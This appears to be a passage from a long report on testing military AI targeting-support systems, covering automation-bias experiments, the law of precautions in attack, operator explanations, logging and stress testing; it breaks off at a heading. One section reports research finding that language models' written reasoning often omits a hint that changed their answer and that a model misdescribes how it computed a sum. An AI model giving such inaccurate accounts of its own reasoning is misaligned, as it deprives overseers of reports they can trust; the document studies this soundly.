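In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which an unknown person appeared near the team, and decided whether to shoot by clicking a mouse.

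Unlike the Israeli study, this one had a correct decision for every clip. Participants could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Someone aiming a rifle at the team was a legitimate target, while someone holding a camera or phone was not. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and the labels were correct in some clips and incorrect in others.

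Correct labels didn't measurably improve decisions, and incorrect ones didn't measurably worsen them. Whether the person in the clip held a rifle or a camera mattered far more, at least in the first of the two series of clips. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logistic regression, its estimates imply that in the sharper footage participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera. On those estimates, most participants shot the person with the camera, so correct labels had plenty of room to improve those decisions.

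In the second series, by contrast, the estimates imply that participants judging the sharper footage by eye were right about 95% of the time, so even perfect labels could have raised their accuracy by only about five percentage points.

Labels may have had an effect even though the experiment found "no measurable effect". The 81 participants made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four analyses. In the sharper footage of the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, with a standard error of 0.21. For a decision that people would otherwise get right half the time, that is compatible with anything from about 40% to 60% correct. The experiment could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points in the accuracy of decisions about whom to shoot, which an army would want to know about.

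Dobos and colleagues suggest several reasons why participants might have ignored the labels. The researchers had told participants that labels could be wrong, so some may have disregarded them all. People also tend to trust what they can see for themselves, and they may prefer a familiar method to a new one. The experiment can't separate these reasons, and a mouse click doesn't show whether someone read the label, ignored it or never noticed it. A second group without the warning would have shown how much the warning mattered. Armies ought to tell operators that software makes mistakes, but if a vague warning leads operators to ignore the software completely, the unit loses any help it could have provided. Telling operators which mistakes to expect, and how often, might work better.

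### Does bias or aversion dominate?

The three military studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

| | Kahn and colleagues | Shereshevsky and co-authors | Dobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 US cadets, compared with 702 civilians | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | 81 Australian trainee officers |
| Decision | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Approve a strike or not | Shoot a person or not |
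| Evidence apart from the AI's | A picture, for 7 or 10 seconds | Not described | A video of about 20 seconds |
| When the AI's input arrived | After a first answer | As the information behind a proposed strike | During the video |
| What the researchers counted | Changes to and from the correct answer | Willingness to approve | Correct decisions |
| Result | Fewer errors from wrong advice than civilians | Less willingness than with human sources | No detectable effect of labels |

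The stakes are an obvious explanation. A cadet who misidentifies a picture of an aircraft does no harm, while the Israeli participants had to imagine killing people, and they were most reluctant to follow the AI when many civilians might die. The Israeli study gives the best evidence about stakes because reluctance varied with them within a single experiment. Comparing it with the West Point study is less informative because the two groups also differed in nationality, experience and task.

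How well people can judge for themselves probably matters as much. The Australians could watch the person on the screen, and they appear to have relied on what they saw. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people followed advice more often when the aircraft was harder to identify or when they had done badly in practice. An analyst in a headquarters may have only a blurred image and a database entry, so she may rely on the software more than any of these cadets did. But the high stakes of her decision may make her more cautious. None of the experiments shows which effect would be stronger.

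The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Wrong advice misled them at a low rate, but the rate may be higher with a system such as Maven, which shows its recommendation from the start.

These experiments give little support to either side of the dispute. Shereshevsky is right that legal and ethical writers have often assumed automation bias in targeting without evidence from people who do that work. But the case that aversion dominates rests on approval rates from tasks with no correct answers and on a West Point count that seems to include cases of agreement as rejections. The most defensible conclusion is that cadets usually notice when an AI is wrong about something they can check in a few seconds.

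### What none of the experiments tests

The West Point cadets received wrong advice about half the time, which may have kept them alert. No army would knowingly field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently highly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If soldiers react similarly, the 8.3% error rate from West Point may understate the errors they would make with a detector that is right 95% of the time. A unit should not use that rate to estimate how many wrong targets its analysts will let through.

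The aircraft task also covers only errors of commission. Participants couldn't revise their answers when no advice arrived, so the researchers couldn't tell whether participants had become less careful because they expected a warning.

All the participants in these studies made decisions alone, but in a headquarters the legal adviser may assume that the analyst has checked the label, while the analyst assumes that the legal adviser will catch any mistake. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from an individual's bias. They propose experiments with whole teams.

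The cadets and trainee officers hadn't yet served as officers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend tests with non-commissioned officers and with officers in mid or late career. Practice with one system may matter more than rank, but nobody in these experiments used the same tool for weeks and saw it succeed hundreds of times before encountering one of its mistakes.

Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology to see which made US service members more willing to partner with it. The answers may help a programme office predict whether soldiers will welcome a tool, but more surveys of attitudes won't show whether soldiers will overrule it at the right moment.

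A better experiment would combine the strongest parts of the existing ones. Researchers could give the replica from the Israeli study to serving analysts, using recorded targets whose contents have since been confirmed. Each proposal would come from the AI for some analysts and from a human officer for others, and both sources would be right equally often. Most proposals would be correct, with deliberate errors spread over several weeks. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, would first be trained on the system's typical mistakes. The researchers could then measure how often analysts accepted correct proposals and rejected wrong ones from each source, and compare the trained analysts with untrained ones from the same unit.

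## Testing whether the operator can explain a decision made with the system

An analyst's reliance scores cover hundreds of decisions, but a board of inquiry usually asks about a single one. It may ask why she sent a particular shed to the legal adviser. "The software flagged it" may be a true answer, but it gives the board very little information. A longer, more fluent answer may be worse if she is only repeating the software's own justification. Before deployment, evaluators have to find out whether operators can explain their decisions truthfully and whether the unit keeps the records needed to check those explanations.

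### Three accounts of one strike

Suppose the commander approved the strike on the shed. People who ask why may want any of three accounts:

- The account of the output covers why the software labelled the building a launcher site and ranked it fourth.
- The account of the choice covers why the analyst accepted the label and why the commander approved the strike.
- The legal account covers why the shed was a lawful target, and the strike a lawful way to attack it, on what these people knew at the time.

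One account can be sound while another is missing or false. The software might have ranked the shed highly because of an error in the map, while the analyst accepted the ranking because she saw fresh tracks and a second source confirmed the launcher. Her account of her choice would be sound, and the legal account might be too, even if nobody could explain the ranking. In another case, engineers might trace the ranking perfectly but find that the analyst approved it without looking.

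Before approving, the commander mostly needs the analyst's account of her choice, because it shows him what a person has checked. The legal adviser needs the facts for the legal account and must know which came from software. An investigator needs all three accounts. Engineers need the account of the output to fix the fault. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that such explanations are more useful to designers and troubleshooters than to users.

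An operator can explain the output of some software herself. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that traditional decision-support systems follow fixed rules and always return the same output for the same input. For example, if a program works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. She can't redo the work of a trained image detector, so in a test she should not lose marks for saying "I don't know why it labelled the shed a launcher site", but she should lose marks for inventing a reason.

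### What the law asks of the person who decides

The main treaty rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol. US policy nevertheless requires military personnel to distinguish civilians from armed forces and to take precautions to protect them, as DoD OIG (2026), the office of the Pentagon's inspector general, notes in a report on civilian harm. Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must:

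- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or keep it to a minimum
- refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate

They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

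Britain and several other states have interpreted "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. Opening yesterday's photograph takes one click and is nearly always feasible. Waiting three days for another satellite pass may not be feasible if the launcher could fire tonight. The case is harder if a headquarters sets itself a target of 1,000 strikes a day and its staff then have no time to check. A lawyer could fairly ask whether the checks were impracticable or the headquarters had chosen to skip them.

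Courts judge people on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained, not on what came out later. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of a charge over the devastation of northern Norway. He had wrongly expected a Soviet advance, but the tribunal accepted that the situation as it appeared to him could justify his decision. This standard excuses an honest mistake only if it wasn't careless. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

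A strike is therefore not unlawful just because the system's label was wrong, or lawful just because the system reported high confidence in it. If the analyst could have opened the photograph of the tractor with one click but accepted the label "launcher" anyway, she will struggle to show that she made reasonable use of the information available to her.

None of these rules requires the decider to explain how the software computed its output, just as a commander doesn't have to explain how a radar processes echoes. But to judge how much weight the output deserves, the decider has to know roughly how often the system is wrong in that region, how old its data are and whether any independent evidence supports the output. In the southern district described earlier, only about one flag in six was a launcher. A commander there who approved a strike based on a flag alone could give only a weak legal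 account of the decision, even with a perfect technical explanation of how the system produced the flag.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires each state party to examine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that recommends targets but does not fire on them. States must also investigate suspected war crimes, which will be difficult if nobody can reconstruct how a building came to be on a target list.

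### When the stated reason is not the real one

Software increasingly includes explanations of its output. For an image detector, the explanation is often a heatmap, which is meant to highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected the label. One way to make a heatmap is to calculate how much the detector's score for that label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another is to cover different parts of the photograph and see which ones lower the score when covered.

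A heatmap can look convincing without reflecting what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained values inside image models with random ones, which destroyed what the models had learned. Some kinds of heatmap hardly changed because they mostly traced the outlines in the photograph. An operator could mistake such an outline of a launcher for the model's reason for identifying one. Other kinds of heatmap did change, and so passed the test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, later proved that several popular methods of scoring inputs can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model will behave when an input changes.

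Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output, not why they did. If the shed's doorway is red, the model may have detected part of a launcher, or merely a kind of doorway that was common in its training images of launcher sites. Engineers can test the map by covering the red area and running the detector again. If the score stays at 90%, the doorway wasn't necessary for the label. If the score falls, the result is less conclusive, because the grey square covering the doorway may itself have lowered it.

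Language models add a further problem, because the reasons they write out can omit something that changed their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, and their rates may differ.

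In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another group at Anthropic traced the calculations inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model had learned to do sums separately from learning to describe them, and when asked how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

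Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment with clues so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the clue. An analyst therefore has better grounds to believe steps the model had to write out to reach its answer than a justification it could have written without working through those steps.

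A drafted strike brief is usually a justification of that sort. If one program ranks the shed and a language model then writes the case for striking it, the brief explains the ranking only if the language model had access to what produced the ranking and reported it accurately.

### How an honest analyst repeats a false reason

Suppose the ranking program puts the shed fourth because a seven-year-old database entry lists it as military storage. The language model receives this morning's photograph and some reports, and writes that "fresh vehicle tracks" and a nearby road make the shed a likely launcher site. The analyst reads this, sees two dark lines in the photograph and accepts the ranking. That evening she tells the examiner that the software ranked the shed highly because of the tracks, and that the tracks convinced her too.

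Her statement about the software is false, although she believes it. Her statement about herself is harder to judge, because she may have noticed the lines even without the brief, or she may have seen tracks because she had just read the word. If the commander now hears about tracks from both the brief and the analyst, he may think he has two sources when he has only one.

People are also unreliable at explaining their own decisions when no computer is involved. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed roughly a quarter of the swaps at most. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some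 cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. In an older study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and found that shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right. None of them gave its position as the reason. An analyst who favours whatever is at the top of a list might also fail to mention its position.

The experiments show why evaluators can't treat sincerity as proof that an operator's account is true. Choosing a face is a matter of taste, though, and a trained analyst who has to point to evidence may explain a decision more accurately.

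Evaluators can test whether an analyst is just repeating the system's brief by planting a false reason in it. They keep the recommendation correct, but the brief cites a report for something the report doesn't contain. The analyst should still accept the target if the other evidence supports it, so evaluators can't tell from her reliance score whether she noticed the error. If she later gives the false reason as her own and never opened the report, she was repeating the brief.

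### The reconstruction test

Armies already review exercises afterwards, and a test of explanation can be part of that review. It needs an account from memory that the operator can't revise later, and detailed logs to compare it with. It could run as follows:

1. On the day of the exercise, an examiner picks decisions by a random draw and adds some with seeded errors or false reasons. The analyst doesn't know beforehand which ones the examiner will pick.
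2. Before she learns whether she was right, she describes each decision from memory: what she saw, what she checked, what part the software played and what she was unsure of. The examiner records her account.
3. She then sees the records and may correct herself. The examiner keeps both versions.
4. The examiner divides the account into separate claims and compares each one with the logs.
5. The examiner asks what would have changed her decision.

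It matters that the operator doesn't yet know the outcome when she explains her decision. If she learns that the shed was empty, she may sincerely remember doubts she never had.

For the shed, the marking might look like this:

| The analyst's claim | What the records show | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "I looked at yesterday's image as well." | She opened it for 40 seconds before accepting | Supported |
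| "A second source put a launcher there." | The second report repeats the same intercept as the first | Contradicted |
| "The software ranked it fourth because of the tracks." | The ranking program received no images | Contradicted |
| "The new roof bothered me." | Nothing either way | Uncheckable |

Marking each claim in an operator's explanation makes it harder to pass by speaking well. It also distinguishes types of error that need different remedies. An analyst who mistook one intercept for two may need a display that shows where each report came from. It is more serious if an analyst said she had opened an image when she had not, though she may be confusing the case with another.

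An analyst who makes 300 decisions in a day will not remember a particular routine one. For routine decisions, she can write a single line when she decides ("tracks, plus intercept from Tuesday"), and the examiner can use it in place of her account from memory. If she corrects a lapse of memory after seeing the records, her score should drop only slightly. The examiner should be much more suspicious if she gives a new reason only after seeing them.

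Evaluators can also test her answer to the last question. Suppose she says she would have rejected the shed if there had been no tracks. Some weeks later, evaluators give her a similar case with the tracks removed. One acceptance proves little, since the other evidence may have been stronger than she realised. But if she named tracks as decisive in ten cases and accepts eight of the ten versions without them, she was relying on something else.

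The examiner also needs to test enough decisions. If an analyst can't properly account for one decision in ten, a random sample of 10 decisions will miss the problem about 35% of the time, and a sample of 30 will miss it about 4% of the time. At 15 minutes per decision, 30 decisions take seven and a half hours for each analyst. That is a lot of time for a unit preparing to deploy, but the unit could spread the decisions over several exercises.

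Examiners should mark an analyst's explanation separately from her decision. If she truthfully describes how she reached a wrong answer, she should get full marks for the explanation and lose marks for reliance. If one mark covers both, analysts will learn to defend their mistakes.

### What the unit has to record

The logs have to preserve what the operator could see when she decided, because by the time of an inquiry the database, the model and the screen may all have changed. For each recommendation, the unit needs to keep:

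- the data that went in, with the date and origin of each item
- the version of every model involved and, for a language model, its instructions and the documents it received
- the output exactly as it appeared on the screen, including the rank, the score and any warnings
- which items the operator opened, when, and for how long
- every change that anyone made to the label, the location or the wording, and who made it
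- the decision, the time, the person responsible and that person's reason in a line

The unit has to store the system's output because running the software again may not reproduce it. A language model can give a different answer to the same question the next day, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. The unit should also keep rejected recommendations. Otherwise investigators will see only the targets that people approved, and can't tell whether the staff rejected half of what they saw or nothing. Investigators also need the lowest-ranked targets, since a person may never have seen a launcher that the software ranked four-hundredth.

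The time a document was open is useful but crude evidence of whether the commander read it. Most people take more than a minute to read a one-page brief of 400 words, so if the log shows that it was open for 14 seconds, the commander can't truthfully claim to have read it all. Ten minutes wouldn't prove that he read it, because he may have been away from the screen. Some staff will also leave pages open for appearances' sake once they know that investigators look at the times.

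A force can act properly and still be unable to prove it. DoD OIG recounts that its 2021 evaluation found US Central Command and its subordinate commands had followed doctrine and procedure for strikes in the command's region. But their paperwork on civilian casualties was incomplete, and Central Command could neither show that its subordinates had followed policy nor draw the proper lessons.

Records may not even show whether AI was used in a strike. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when people asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. This is a critic's summary of the reply, but if it is accurate, nobody could explain the AI output for those strikes, or say whether there was any.

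The origin of the data can be just as hard to establish. Another inspector general's audit examined Advana, the Pentagon's department-wide data platform. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reports that 78 of 387 source systems supplied data without a data-sharing agreement, and that Advana lacked effective checks on whether incoming data were accurate and complete. The office in charge didn't notify the owners of the source systems when a transfer went wrong, and it accepted only two of the audit's 12 recommendations. The audit shows that a log may accurately record a figure that was already wrong when it arrived, an error an operator can't discover from her desk. Advana is a separate system from Maven, however, and the audit doesn't show that targeting data have the same faults.

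### Responsibility beyond the last click

Good records also protect the commander who approved a strike, since the easiest conclusion after a mistake is that the commander should have caught it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person in an automated system who had little control over what happened may similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

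On 16 September 2026, five witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives. The commission named accountability and the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns in its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, discussed the approval button. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, spoke about auditing and reconstructing recommendations, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA spoke about accountability.

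These are expert opinions, not measurements, but the topics belong together. A record of the click proves that someone had authority and used it, but only a reconstruction of the decision can show whether that person had a real chance to notice the mistake.

An investigator should ask what each person could have known and done. If the photograph was on the analyst's screen and she didn't look, the failure is largely hers. If the display showed an old database entry beside a new image without giving the entry's date, the people who designed and accepted the display share the blame with whoever failed to update the entry. If the supplier replaced the model and nobody retested the analysts, the programme office is responsible for that. And if the commander's superiors demanded so many strikes that he had only 14 seconds to approve each one, they knew or should have known that his approvals meant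 little.

Nadibaidze and colleagues describe such arrangements as "distributed agency", in which humans and machines shape a decision together. The term is accurate, but it could become an excuse for holding nobody responsible. Criminal law may not hold anyone responsible either, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who approves a strike on the wrong building by honest mistake will usually not have committed one, although the state is still responsible for violations by its forces. Units can reduce this risk by recording before deployment who is responsible for the age of the data, the error record, the tempo and the final check. The commander remains responsible for the decision to strike, even if he had no time to examine what he approved.

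### Who is left to check the account

After a real strike, somebody outside the unit has to compare the unit's account with what happened on the ground. In 2022, the Pentagon planned to build this capacity through an action plan on civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Defense Department's inspector general reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. Officials then proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Work stalled, even though the secretary had announced no decision by April 2026. None of the objectives was fully complete by the end of September 2025.

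Two of the losses directly affect whether anyone can check an explanation. The Army stopped funding a data platform that was due to start operating on 1 October 2025 and would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the department to operate, needed the platform for three of its nine statutory purposes. The centre also lost many of its staff and leaders. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, relaying reporting by The Intercept, says the centre was cut from 40 people to nine, and that the remaining staff say they may not investigate incidents such as the bombing of the school in Minab.

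One action in the plan required the Joint Staff to standardise how operations and intelligence staff express certainty. If "probable" means 60% to the analyst and 90% to the commander, both can explain a decision truthfully even though neither would have made it with the other's understanding of the word. In a smaller finding, the inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work met the intent of this action, and the Joint Staff disagreed.

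The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own legally required policy on civilian harm. The under secretary for policy replied that the centre still had full-time staff and was therefore operating lawfully, and he rejected the call for a compliance plan. At a congressional hearing that week, the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, attributed some of the disruption to restructuring (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage (The Intercept, 2026).

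The disagreement is mostly about what the law permits and how bad the losses are. The department still counts civilian deaths, and acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that this figure leaves out anyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A count of deaths is also not enough to check an operator's account. A unit's logs can show whether an analyst opened an image, but somebody still has to find out who was in the building.

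*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department developed an AI assistant to speed up some of this work. A defence official quoted in The New Republic called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Maven might well help staff notice a school before a strike. But if Maven also supplied the recommendation for the strike, an investigator who relies on its records alone will repeat any error in them. An AI assistant's summary of those records needs the same checking as a strike brief.

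Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, wrote in August that the backlash could lead to the programme being partly restored, and the under secretary expected a review of the department's civilian-harm policy to finish by the end of 2026.

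## Testing under time pressure, fatigue and poor information

Operators can pass every test described so far in a quiet classroom and still fail on duty. In a simulator study reported in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), researchers reminded pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots then shut down an engine after a single false warning message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

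The pilots knew the right answer but didn't act on it. A pilot answering a written question about fire warnings already knows what to think about, whereas in the cockpit she has to notice the problem herself while doing something else. People tested in a classroom are also rested and have reliable data and plenty of time.

Michael Hay, a US Army psychologist, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the Army should study soldiers' use of AI at its combat training centres, because civilian experiments can't reproduce extreme fatigue, danger and broken communications. He wants experiments that vary stress, fatigue or tempo and measure the effect. Evaluators should change one pressure at a time at first, because a unit that fails when it is short of sleep, rushed and without radio contact won't know which problem to fix.

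Evaluators also need two equally difficult sets of recorded cases. Half of the analysts judge set A in normal conditions and set B under pressure, and the other half do the reverse, so that neither practice nor an easier set can explain the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance to bad advice from 0.60 to 0.40, they need nearly 100 usable errors in each condition, which usually requires pooling results from many analysts. A final run should combine time pressure, fatigue and poor information, since they tend to occur together in war.

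### Short deadlines

Time pressure is the easiest of these conditions to reproduce. Evaluators can give the analyst the time per case that the headquarters expects in a campaign, then halve it. The shorter deadline mainly affects how she relies on the system, because she may know that she should open yesterday's photograph but not have time to do it.

Most of the experiments in this section found that people rely on advice more when they have less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. This difference is small. A pathologist who first estimated 40% and saw advice of 60% would, on average, have ended at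 49.6% without pressure and 50.8% with it. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates about 7% of the time with or without pressure, but the resulting errors were more severe under pressure. More experienced specialists gave the advice less weight.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), also on pathologists, suggests that time pressure may make people less selective about the advice they follow. Without time pressure, the pathologists followed advice more closely when it was near their own estimate. That link appeared to weaken under pressure, so they might accept implausible advice more easily, although the paper offers this only as a possibility.

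In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared faces with help from a simulated facial-recognition system. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 31.1% under low time pressure, 45.3% under medium and 44.4% under high. If nobody abandoned a wrong answer that the system agreed with, these figures correspond to resistance of about 0.69, 0.55 and 0.56. The differences between the three levels of time pressure were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

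In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, however, people did not depend more on an aid that was 85% reliable when they were under time pressure. They had good reason not to, because they were more accurate without it. According to the paper, earlier studies that did find an effect used much tighter deadlines. Reviews of the evidence differ. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls it robust and uses one-hour and four-hour deadlines to check a new measure of reliance, while *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) calls it conflicting. An army has to measure the effect with its own task and deadlines rather than use a figure from these experiments.

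Whether operators see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer also matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) predicted that pressure would increase over-reliance when people saw the advice from the start, but not necessarily when they had to answer first. Answering first takes longer, and a headquarters in a hurry is likely to drop that step, so the exercise should use the screen exactly as operators will use it.

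Soldiers are sometimes right to rely more on a system under pressure. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy has launched aircraft this way many times in similar conditions, and few targeting tools have a comparable record.

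### Workload and the NASA checklist study

Evaluators can raise the analyst's workload by doubling the number of recommendations an hour, or by giving her a second job such as answering messages and keeping a radio log. The extra work makes it harder for her to understand the system as well as to rely on it appropriately. Evaluators can use the pausing test to check whether she still notices warning signs when she is busy.

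A second task can also change which display works best. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing how confident the automation was did not make people more accurate or faster at managing unmanned vehicles. Some earlier experiments in which participants had another task to do at the same time did find a benefit from graded warnings. A supplier's test on people with nothing else to do may therefore overstate or understate how much a display helps soldiers who have a second task.

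Military writers often cite a study of automation and crews conducted at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1990 and described in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994). Twenty-four pilots from one airline formed 12 two-person crews, trained for a day and flew a realistic simulator. Four crews read from a paper checklist. Four touched a screen to confirm each item, which the computer then verified. The other four had a screen that checked about 70% of the items automatically.

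*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported on a flight simulation. On the final flight, a fire warning lit up for nine seconds just after take-off. Both engines then lost power, the right one more severely. Shutting down the left engine was an error. According to Segal, one of the four crews using paper checklists wrongly shut down an engine, as did two of the four that confirmed items by hand and three of the four with the automatic checklist. One of those last three crews restarted the engine immediately. All 12 crews landed safely.

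Later accounts make the study sound stronger than it was. Aviation Today gives the error rates as 25% with paper checklists and 75% with automatic ones, but those figures represent one crew out of four and three crews out of four. If the type of checklist made no difference and four of the eight crews were going to make the error anyway, at least three of those four would be in the automatic group about 24% of the time by chance. Hay writes that crews with automated cues talked less, but Segal found no significant difference in how much the groups spoke (p = 0.73). The crews with automated cues did discuss fewer pieces of information about the aircraft. In an exercise, evaluators should therefore count the facts that people pass to each other, not how much they talk.

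The study also suggests that an umpire's ratings can miss serious errors. An experienced pilot sat in the cockpit and scored every crew. Three of the four crews in the automatic group shut down the wrong engine, yet he gave that group the highest marks for communication and decision-making, 4.3 out of 5, against about 3.9 for the paper group. He also tended to give higher marks to crews that spoke less. An officer watching a targeting cell in an exercise may also be impressed by calm, quick work, so the unit needs counts of caught errors as well as the officer's opinion.

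Segal also cites a comparison by Costley and colleagues of crews in an older Boeing 737 and a more automated version. Crews in the automated aircraft were about 10% less active in quiet parts of the flight but about 50% more active in busy ones. If targeting software has a similar effect, a test in a quiet period will overstate how much it helps in a busy one.

### Lack of sleep

Evaluators can test analysts when they are rested and again at the end of a night shift or on the fourth day of a field exercise. Both tests should include some cases without the software. If a tired analyst's judgement gets worse by the same amount with and without the software, the problem is general tiredness rather than her use of the system.

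Lack of sleep makes it harder for an analyst to rely on the system appropriately, because checking its output takes effort, and harder to explain her decisions, because tired people remember less of what they did. She is also a poor judge of her own fitness. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people who slept four or six hours a night for two weeks developed lapses as serious as those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, but they were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined.

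That experiment didn't involve AI advice. Hay hypothesizes that a sleep-deprived unit might make far more AI-related errors than a rested one, and suggests that the Army test this, perhaps as part of MASTR-E, its existing research on soldiers' performance. A useful result would be a limit, such as the number of hours awake after which an analyst may no longer approve a target alone.

### Lost communications

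During a scenario, evaluators can cut the analyst's link to a second sensor, stop the map from updating or make the legal adviser unreachable. They should do this both with an error message, to test whether she knows which outputs depended on the lost link, and without one, to test whether she notices the failure at all. The second test is harder because an outdated map still looks normal.

When the link fails, understanding is the condition most at risk, because an analyst who mistakes a frozen picture for a live one will misjudge every recommendation that depends on it. Explaining the decision also becomes harder, since she has to account for what she couldn't see. Hay compares practising without AI to practising with a map and compass in case GPS fails. The exercise should continue for several hours with no AI, so that the unit learns how many cases it can handle by hand and how accurately.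 If it can handle very few, the commander needs to know before the link fails in a real operation.

### Stale and falsified data

Evaluators can easily plant an old record in an exercise. They can put a seven-year-old entry beside a new photograph, as in the disputed reports about Minab, and vary whether the screen shows the entry's date. If analysts catch the problem only when the date is visible, the screen needs to be improved. If they miss it either way, they need more training or more time.

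Tests with falsified data need more preparation, because a competent enemy makes its false data consistent. A team playing the enemy could place decoys, forge a document and send the same false report through two channels so that it seems to come from two sources. The team should leave at least one clue that a careful analyst could find. The false data should be kept in a separate copy of the database so that none of it is used in a real operation.

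Time pressure, fatigue and poor information strain a soldier's ability to understand, rely on and explain an AI system. An analyst can understand the software perfectly, explain her reasons sincerely and still be wrong about the facts. *The Data Is the Target*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to both signals intelligence and open sources, and the article uses the case to illustrate the risk of combining them.

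### A commander who wants speed

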